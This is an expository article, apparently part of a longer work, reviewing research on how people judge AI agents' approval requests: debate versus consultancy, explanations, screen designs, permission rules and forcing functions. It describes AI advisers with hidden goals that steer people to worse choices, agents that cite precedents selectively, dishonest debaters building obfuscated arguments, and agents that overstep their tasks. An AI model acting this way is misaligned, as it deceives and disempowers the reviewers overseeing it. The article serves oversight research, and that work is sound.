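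People can also follow an AI's arguments to a clearly worse choice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions. Advisers with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, and most people still called those advisers helpful.

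### Whether expertise helps

IT之家 reports that how far people followed the agent in Anthropic's trial did not vary reliably with their experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. The trial had only 50 analysts, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Expertise may also have made little difference because both options were defensible, which left no mistake for an expert to find.

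Expertise seems to help more when an answer can be wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. People with more expertise more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, though they finished less of the test. All participants had to talk through their thinking as they worked, which may have made them more careful than usual.

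Even the best experts can do worse with a computer aid. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection.

To judge the database deletion, a reviewer most needs to know what depends on the twelve tables. A database specialist from another department would lack that knowledge and would depend on the agent almost as much as a beginner would. The analysts who knew statistics but not farming were in a similar position.

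### The same recommendation with and without reasons

An experiment on innovation proposals comes closer to isolating the effect of written reasons. Researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington asked 228 experienced evaluators to screen nearly 50 entries to an MIT innovation challenge. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the consultancy Okoone, the evaluators did some evaluations without AI. In others, they saw a language model's verdict of "pass" or "reject", either alone or with a written explanation. The researchers compared the results with the judgements of four human experts.

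Seeing only the model's verdict brought evaluators' decisions closer to the experts', but adding an explanation removed that improvement. Explanations had the strongest effect when the model recommended rejection. Evaluators followed that recommendation more often, rejecting substantially more proposals that the experts wanted to advance but also advancing fewer that the experts would have rejected.

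Evaluators who saw the model's verdict agreed with it about 75% of the time, with or without an explanation, compared with 54% for those who never saw the verdict. A study that measured only agreement would therefore find that showing the verdict had an effect but adding an explanation did not.

Invented numbers show how an explanation can change decisions without changing agreement. Suppose the model recommends rejecting 60 of 100 proposals and passing 40.

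| | Verdict alone | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections accepted (of 60) | 45 | 51 |
| Passes accepted (of 40) | 30 | 24 |
| Total agreement | 75 | 75 |
| Proposals advanced | 45 | 33 |

The evaluators advance either 45 proposals (30 passes they accept and 15 rejections they overrule) or 33 (24 and 9). Agreement is identical, but 12 fewer proposals go forward in the second case. In the terms used for approval requests, the explanations in the real experiment lowered both the unsafe approval rate and the legitimate approval rate. They made people stricter, whereas the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong. In both experiments, the explanations seem to have pulled people towards the AI's recommendation instead of helping them judge whether it was right.

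The researchers also studied "productive overrides", in which a person independently checks a persuasive recommendation and correctly overrules it. Okoone reports that explanations made these less common but doesn't say by how much. One way to measure them is the share of the model's wrong recommendations that people correct. An agent that requests approval always recommends its own action, so for these requests the share is 100% minus the unsafe approval rate.

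"Wrong" here means the four experts disagreed. They were judging early-stage ideas, and some proposals they liked would presumably have failed. Deleting a table that a billing report still needs is a much clearer mistake.

The effect is also hard to apply to agents because the explanations made people more likely to reject proposals. The researchers suggest that people give negative information more weight, and that rejecting a proposal feels safer because it commits nobody to anything. The database agent argues for an action that can't be undone. Its reasons may have to overcome the caution that strengthened the reasons for rejection, so they could affect approvals less than the explanations affected rejections.

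## Whether an opposing argument protects the reviewer

A company could have a second AI model argue against the database agent's request, to help the reviewer the way an opposing lawyer helps a judge. Researchers have studied this idea since 2018, but mostly with questions that have known answers, not with actions awaiting approval.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for training AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents see a question or a proposed action, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

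In one example, Alice and Bob debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess these points but doesn't have to think of them. The debate stays short because it follows only one of the many possible lines of argument.

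The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say needs testing in each setting. It looks plausible for the database agent. If the agent says nothing uses the twelve tables, an opponent can refute this by finding one report that does. But an opponent could also say some forgotten program might use them, and the agent might need days to rule that out.

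Irving and colleagues also used the theory of computation to analyze debate. A judge who can quickly check a finished solution can settle any problem in the class NP with the help of one adviser. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger and includes working out who should win a game of Go with a limited number of moves. This result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes, so it describes the most that debate could achieve.

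The judge in their one experiment was a program, not a person. It tried to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels of each image, and got 59.4% right when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the liar could change its answer along the way. An agent would probably also find a weak precedent harder to defend if it had to state which past case it relies on, and why, before an opponent replies.

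Irving and colleagues intended debate for training, after which an agent could act without a debate. Helping a reviewer decide on a live request is a different use, but most experiments with people are relevant to it because they measure whether a judge reaches the right answer after reading a debate.

### An approval request as a consultancy

These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer without an opponent and the judge can often ask questions. The experimenters choose the answer at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong one half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

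The reviewer of an approval request is in the same position. The agent proposes the deletion, argues for it and answers any questions, and nobody argues against it. The agent that argued for one option to Anthropic's 50 analysts was also a consultant in this sense.

Consultancy is harsher than ordinary approval work because it can force an adviser to defend a wrong answer, whereas an agent chooses its own side and most of its requests are acceptable. Kenton et al., in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, let advisers choose which answer to defend, with language models as judges. The judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy, so the advantage of having an opponent doesn't seem to depend on forcing advisers to defend errors.

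### Arguments that did not help

Early results with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked 194 online workers hard questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and workers had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw short extracts that writers had picked to support each answer, and some saw the extracts and a written argument for each answer. The extracts made people more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

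The two arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other, so the researchers added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). This time 16 carefully selected judges had five minutes for each decision. Under the simpler of two payment schemes, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and extracts, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and rebuttals. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.

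### Skilled debaters and a hidden text

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with similar questions in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. The judge could ask questions and chose when to end the debate.

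Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

Judges made mistakes for different reasons in consultancies and debates. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong answer, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. A reviewer who approves as soon as the agent's case sounds convincing makes the same mistake as the judges who stopped after one round.

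Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why their debates helped when Parrish's didn't. In their debates, another reply was always possible, and judges could ask questions. Parrish's judges could also skim the story, and may have learned more from that than from the arguments. An approval request is closer to Michael's design on this last point, because the agent can search the company's records and the reviewer usually hasn't read them.

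The experiment didn't test the two conditions with exactly the same people at the same time, because the researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, months after the debates began. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 quoted little and often repeated itself, and judges caught it more easily when it was defending a wrong answer.

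### More persuasive advocates

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used newer models, which argued better, as debaters and consultants on questions from the same collection. Their 21 human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who read a finished debate, so a company could probably have the two models argue before the request reaches the reviewer.

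Khan and colleagues also made the advocates more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Model judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more, but they became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so the selection mainly improved their consultants' arguments for wrong ones.

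Training an agent on approvals could likewise make it a more persuasive consultant. There is little evidence that people respond as the model judges did. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% when skilled humans replaced GPT-4 as debaters and fell from 80% to 74% when they replaced it as consultants. Both changes fit the pattern, but either could be due to chance.

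### Quotations checked against the source

Both experiments let advisers prove that a quotation was real. In Michael's, advisers could use up to 250 of the 750 characters in each turn to quote the story, and the screen highlighted these quotations in yellow. In Khan's, a program compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and judges were to trust only verified ones. Khan and colleagues write that without this tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

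Debate beat consultancy even though consultants had verified quotations too, so the quotations don't explain the difference. In Michael's study, the human consultants quoted more of the story per round than the debaters did, and judges still made more mistakes with consultants. An accurate quotation can leave out the sentence that changes its meaning, but an opponent who has read the same page can quote that sentence.

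The harness could check every quotation in an approval request against the approval log and mark those that match. If the agent quotes "approved" from the March record, the mark would confirm that the word is there. The opponent could then quote the next line, which limits the approval to a test copy, and that quotation would be marked too. The marks would not show that the log itself is accurate.

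### How much of the benefit needs a rebuttal

People may benefit simply from hearing two sides, whether or not the sides answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of their answering each other, though its judge is a model. In "double consultancy", the judge reads arguments for both answers, and neither adviser sees what the other wrote.

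| Judge's accuracy | One consultant | Two separate consultants | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Having a second side accounted for almost all of the gain on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Debates with one turn each also worked as well as debates with two. An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* similarly reports that most of the benefit for model judges came from the critic's first message. If people respond in the same way, one short objection beside an approval request might achieve most of what a long exchange would. However, Parrish's one-turn arguments failed, which is a reason to doubt this.

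An opponent may help less where a model replaces the human reviewer, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Kenton et al. found that debate beat consultancy on every task, but it reliably beat letting the model judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. The current version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that debate improved on consultancy in code, logic and mathematics only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

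### Contested claims and unfamiliar science

People who judge questions about short stories have no prior opinions about them. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them all to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Each person gave an answer, heard from one or two AI advisers over three rounds, and answered again. The advisers could cite reference sources.

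Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy barely changed with consultancy, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views. Among sceptics, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

In 140 consultancy sessions, a person began with the right answer and the lone adviser argued for the wrong one. These people resemble a reviewer who would have rejected a bad action without the agent's rationale, and they switched to the wrong answer in 51% of the sessions. In the 83 sessions where a person began with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 75% switched to the right answer. The advisers' arguments therefore carried some information, since people switched more often when the adviser was right.

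We can restate these results as approval rates by treating one debater in a debate as the agent and the other as its opponent. A judge who is right 84% of the time then sides with a correct agent 84% of the time and with a mistaken one 16% of the time. The consultancy figures below come from Rahman and colleagues' counts and from Michael and colleagues' averages, assuming that half of the consultants in Michael and colleagues' study were right.

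| | Accepted right answers from the agent | Accepted wrong answers from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, no opponent | about 88% | 40% |
| Stories, with an opponent | 84% | 16% |
| COVID-19 claims, no opponent | 84% | 63% |
| COVID-19 claims, with an opponent | 70% | 30% |

The opponent made people stricter and better at telling correct from incorrect. Discrimination (d') rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 for the stories and from 0.7 to 1.1 for the COVID-19 claims.

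The loss in the first column matters more for approvals than it did in these experiments, because most requests are good. If 90 of 100 requests are acceptable, the COVID-19 rates imply that an opponent would stop about three more bad actions and block about 12 more good ones. That is worthwhile if a wrongful approval does at least four times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. With the rates for stories, it is worthwhile if a wrongful approval does about 1.5 times as much harm. These figures are rough, because a reviewer who knew that the agent was usually right would probably favour it in both conditions. They suggest using an opponent for irreversible deletions but not for routine edits.

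*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger experiment with 507 people. It covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, and about half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a consultant.

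The rise in accuracy after debate is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028), but the comparison with consultancy is less certain. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Each group had roughly 80 to 90 people, so the nine-point gap in final accuracy could well be chance. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from, which may be one reason people ended up right only 57.6% of the time.

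Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2, fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 (a drop that could be due to chance), and fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for a small open model. These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the figures don't show how well a current model would do as a reviewer.

From 2023 to late 2026, debate has fairly consistently beaten consultancy with human judges, by around ten percentage points. Final accuracy has ranged from 58% to 88% and was highest on questions that a passage in a hidden text could settle.

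### Style still sways the judge

An opposing argument doesn't cancel the effect of presentation on the reviewer. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had two models argue over who was guilty in a detective story. They then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways: giving more emphasis to the information that came first, adding length, using jargon or relying on faulty logic. Each of 369 people read one debate, either original or rewritten, and named the culprit.

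The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. No single technique had a clear effect, because too few people saw each one.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges, so the average piece of jargon probably has a smaller effect than they found. But training an agent on approvals would apply a similar selection, because it reinforces whatever gets approved. The agent's opponent would need to be good at persuading reviewers as well as finding evidence, and a reviewer who sides with the better writer isn't much safer than one who hears no opponent.

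### A fourth migration

In an invented example, an agent requests approval to migrate a shop's orders database to a new server on a Tuesday afternoon. Its rationale cites the last three migrations it found in the change log, all of which did finish without a fault. The company has a second model, acting as the opponent, search the same log for the past case that counts most against the request. The second model finds a fourth migration, in August, that failed.

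| | New request | Three cited migrations | August migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of database | 400 GB | 5 to 20 GB | 350 GB |
| New orders arriving during the move | Yes | No, done at night | Yes |
| Backup available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | | No fault | Shop offline for 52 minutes |

The opponent quotes the incident report, and the harness confirms that the quoted words appear in it. According to the report, the copy took hours because the database was large, and new orders kept arriving faster than they could be copied. When the engineers switched servers, recent orders were missing, and the engineers had to take the shop offline to restore them.

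The August failure is the closer match because the two conditions that caused it are also present in the current case. The three successes couldn't have revealed this problem, since no orders arrived while they ran. In lawyers' terms, the opponent has distinguished the agent's precedents and cited a counterexample.

The agent can reply that engineers have since installed a faster copying tool. If the opponent then shows that nobody has used the tool while orders were arriving, the reviewer only has to find out whether the copy can keep up on a Tuesday afternoon, which an engineer can test. The reviewer could also ask the agent to do the migration at night, which would remove one of the two differences between this migration and the successful cases.

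This repairs the selective citation, and the reviewer didn't have to search the log to find out what the agent left out.

An opponent that finds nothing also gives the reviewer evidence that the action is safe. Suppose the opponent finds a relevant failure for 80% of dangerous actions and raises a misleading one for 10% of safe actions. If it reports nothing, the odds that the action is safe rise by a factor of 0.90/0.20, or 4.5. But this works only if the opponent is allowed to report nothing. A model instructed to object every time will also object to safe actions, and the reviewer will learn to ignore it. Irving and colleagues' original game lets both agents give the same answer, although most of the experiments assigned them opposite sides.

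### Opponents can cherry-pick too

If 1% of a company's migrations fail, a log of 300 will contain at least one failure about 95% of the time. An opponent could cite that failure against almost any request. One hand-picked success and one hand-picked failure aren't a fair sample, so the reviewer also needs the total numbers of successes and failures.

Irving and colleagues describe a way to settle a dispute about totals without reading every record. Suppose the agent says that 12 of 1,200 runs failed and the opponent disagrees. The agent must say how many failed in each half of the list. If its total is false, at least one of these figures must be too, and the opponent says which. The agent then divides that half, and they repeat the process. After 11 divisions, a single run is left, and the reviewer opens its record to see who was right. An agent with an honest count can always defend it,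 because it can give true figures at every step.

A database query would do the same job faster for a log with clear entries. The method is more useful when someone has to read each record to decide whether it counts as a failure, as with the damaged seals that NASA counted as successes.

### What neither side can see

Debate only works if the debaters can reveal the evidence. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that nobody sees, which argument can't settle. If the August migration had lost some orders without anyone noticing, the log would list it as a success. The opponent would find nothing wrong, and the reviewer would become more confident for no good reason. A second copy of the same model may also overlook whatever the agent overlooked.

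### Two cases that are equally close

Suppose the new database were 150 GB and the migration were due in the evening, when a few orders still come in. The agent could reasonably say that this migration is more like the successful ones, and the opponent could reasonably say that it is more like the one in August. The opponent would have no lie to expose, and the reviewer would probably side with whichever of them had the better argument or the better style.

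The sensible response is to admit that the precedents don't settle the question. Irving and colleagues would have judges reward a debater who admits this and can justify it. Judges' confidence is also a useful signal. When Khan and colleagues kept only decisions in which the judge was at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, keeping only decisions with confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. Judges in these experiments had to pick an answer even when they were unsure, but an unsure reviewer can postpone the migration or try it on a copy first.

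### Arguments too long to check

An agent's case may also have too many parts for anyone to examine. Michael and colleagues describe how this happened in debates that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran on physics problems. The dishonest debater would build a long argument from many small steps. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither could say which step was wrong. Researchers call such an argument an obfuscated argument.

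An argument that depends on many claims can be hard to attack even when its conclusion is probably false. Suppose a migration plan is safe only if 200 separate claims about the system are all true, and each has a 99.5% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are true is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37%, so the plan is probably unsafe. But any one claim the opponent challenges will almost certainly turn out to be true, which will make the agent look reliable. The opponent's best argument is that at least one of the 200 claims is probably false, and the reviewer can't confirm that by checking just one.

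Michael and colleagues didn't find this to be much of a problem in their own debates, where a few short quotations usually settled the question and debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. An appeal to one past approval is similarly easy to settle. "Forty runs without a fault" is harder, because it combines many pieces of weak evidence, and showing that one run was different hardly weakens it. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated. They say this would need testing, since people often find arguments from probability hard to judge.

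In the original debate proposal, the honest debater might have to carry out an exponentially long computation to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed versions in which the honest side always has a winning strategy that takes far less work (a polynomial amount), even if the dishonest side does exponentially more. These proofs are about idealised debaters and don't show that a manager with five minutes could follow the result.

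### From stories to approvals

The experiments on stories apply best to requests that depend on the contents of a record. Like questions about a story, whether someone approved the March clean-up and whether that approval covered live data can be checked against a text hidden from the reviewer. Advisers can search the text and a program can verify their quotations, so the reviewer only has to compare a few lines.

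These results carry over less well to judging whether two cases are alike or whether an action will work, because a change log has gaps that a complete story with a fixed answer doesn't, and Tuesday's migration hasn't happened yet. People did worse on the COVID-19 claims and the unfamiliar science, which are closer in difficulty to these judgments.

The judges in the debate experiments also had more reason to pay attention than the testers in Anthropic's study. The judges had agreed to read arguments and had no other work to finish, and Liu and colleagues made participants wait a minimum time on each speech. The testers were in the middle of a coding task, and 86% of them approved a dangerous command. An objection below that command would have helped only those who read it. A prominent warning that another model disagrees might make more people stop, but none of these debate experiments tested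 one.

The time full debates take limits how often a company could use them. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each. At that rate, a reviewer with 100 requests a day would need more than 18 hours to review them all.

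## Approval procedures that have been tested

Researchers have also tested procedures that take less time than a debate. Most change what the reviewer sees or when they see it, and a few take some decisions away from the reviewer.

### Recorded facts in place of the agent's account

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues published an experiment on a kind of mistake that nobody can catch by looking at a single action. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks harmless. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it breaks the user's instruction. A truthful precedent wouldn't help here, because the auditor may have received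 ten earlier files called report.csv that held only totals.

Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens, with 20 people assigned to each screen. The first screen showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact arguments. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of earlier events in time order. The fourth showed the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and summarized their combined effect in a statement above the buttons. In the invoice example, reviewers read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and now proposed to send it, and they had to judge for themselves whether that was allowed.

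| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Discrimination, d' | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with linked summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33.2 s |

The d' values, calculated here from the pooled rates, rise at each step, but people with fuller screens were also stricter. The criterion c rose from −0.75 with the plainest screen to −0.19 with the linked summary. Under the signal detection model, people would have approved about 45% of unsafe requests and 95% of legitimate ones if only discrimination had improved. By this estimate, roughly a third of the fall in unsafe approvals came from better discrimination and the rest from greater caution.

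Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding facts. The linked summary, which only rearranged the facts, reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so it may have had no effect. The summary saved people about five seconds per decision compared with the log.

The facts on the last screen come from a program that records what the agent does and which files it uses to make others. It never reads the agent's description of its work. A similar program could show the database agent's reviewer that the March approval covered a test copy and that the new request is for a live database. Nobody appears to have tested showing reviewers such a statement about a precedent.

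When most requests are good, the fuller screens would block more good actions than bad ones. If 90 requests in 100 are acceptable, replacing the short description with the linked summary would stop about three more bad actions and block about five more good ones. The change is worthwhile if a wrongful approval does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If only one request in 100 is bad, a wrongful approval has to do about 19 times as much harm. The reviewer would also spend an extra 28 minutes on every 100 requests. These figures assume that people would behave the same way when bad requests are rare. Hossain and colleagues doubt this, because people who seldom see a violation may stop looking for one.

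The linked summary did not reduce approvals of unsafe requests when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the summary and 7 of 30 with the plain log. The summary's accuracy also depends on the program that generates it. In a separate test, the program detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. When some of the records were missing, it detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier events, down from 86%. Reviewers may trust a wrong statement from this program more than one from the agent. Hossain and colleagues call for a study that shows people deliberately wrong summaries, but they have not yet run one.

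### Clearer summaries of the agent's steps

Most agents already list their steps, and a company might try to make that list easier to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

The first study used the ordinary list of steps. In one task, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those six people noticed. The list showed what the agent had done, but people found it long and repetitive.

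The second study compared three kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two formats were used with different tasks, so the comparison is only rough. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. An appeal to precedent can lead to the same mistake, because a clean-up that reviewers approved in March and June seems to come from a sensible process, regardless of what now depends on the twelve tables.

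In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with it and four with the ordinary list. They were right on 37 of 48 answers with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the ordinary list, which is no meaningful difference. They identified wrong answers faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary list. Few decisions went into that comparison, so the true increase could be much smaller.

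The new interface may have raised confidence partly because it relied on the agent's own account. It showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent had recorded as complete, even if the agent was wrong. Hossain and colleagues' summary used independently recorded events, and people who saw it had better-calibrated confidence than people who saw the log. The two experiments used different tasks, so the contrast is weak evidence at best.

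### Rules written in advance

People who are tired of approval prompts could make some decisions once, before the agent starts. Such a standing rule is a kind of precedent that the user sets on purpose and the software applies, so the agent doesn't need to argue for it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, by Ting Yan, reports a preregistered experiment from August 2026 that tested this idea with 113 people from outside the software industry.

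Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven overstepped the assigned task, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the actions that a model had not cleared. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

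People who wrote rules were the least protected. They blocked about 40% of the actions that overstepped the task, compared with 60% for people who decided every action, an adjusted difference of 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended. In the original randomised sample, the difference was 25.0 points, but only 16 people in that sample wrote rules.

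The rules had little effect because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent those decisions back to prompts. Of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rule-writers also approved actions at those prompts more readily than the other groups did, but the experiment can't show why.

Choosing "ask" was understandable, because people had to choose before they knew what the agent would do. Only ten of 35 people chose "never" for the private-information category, where it would have blocked every overstepping action and no useful ones. Across all the categories, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required.

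People can also approve an action in the middle of a task after objecting to it earlier. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they wanted an assistant to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer had answered "never" for an action that later reached them through an "ask" rule, and they approved it in 24 of those cases. In the group with the model filter, the model correctly referred all seven overstepping actions to the person, but people approved them 46% of the time.

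The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. Total time, including writing the rules, was 129 seconds compared with 142, a difference that could be due to chance. The rule-writers felt as much in control as everyone else.

Yan suggests that software could look for patterns in people's approvals and propose narrower rules for them to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. A confirmed rule would specify what the agent may do, which an agent's claim that "you approved this before" does not. However, this method could also turn a series of careless approvals into a permanent permission.

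### The reviewer's own view first

Some procedures, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on them, in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

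Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using a forcing design. The 48% is an average over the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so it doesn't show how much people gain by answering first.

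Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. On the questions the AI got wrong, people chose the right ingredient 49% of the time with no AI, 8% when they saw its suggestion immediately and 27% with forcing. Overall accuracy was 56% with immediate suggestions and 57% with forcing. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so forcing must have lowered accuracy on the questions the AI got right from about 72% to 67%. At the same rates, forcing would have slightly reduced overall accuracy if the AI had been wrong only one time in ten. Most approval requests are acceptable, so forcing makes more sense before a deletion than before a routine edit.

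Judging a case before seeing an AI's recommendation may not help people notice that the AI is getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 24 participants judged each case before they saw the AI's recommendation, and another 24 saw the recommendation first. The AI's reliability declined during the experiment. Afterwards, only three people in each group reported noticing. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, eight of those who had judged first said it had become less reliable, compared with ten of the others. People who judged first also became less confident in their initial judgements, although these were as accurate as before. A reviewer who always decided first might similarly fail to notice if a database agent began to make mistakes after working well forty times.

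Another approach is to ask reviewers pointed questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan's steps. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

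People accepted the fewest flawed plans after the questions about assumptions and the most after the what-if exercise. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the group with no exercise. The paper's abstract is more positive, stating that the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance".

As reported, a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks shows that questions about assumptions made people less accurate than no exercise at all. But it also shows people doing better on flawed plans than on sound ones, the reverse of the raw results. Ghosh and colleagues may have coded accuracy backwards in this analysis, in which case it would favour the questions about assumptions. Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone.

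If questions about assumptions do help, they would be well suited to cases where an agent appeals to precedent. A reviewer who had to write down the assumptions behind the March approval might remember that it was for a test copy.

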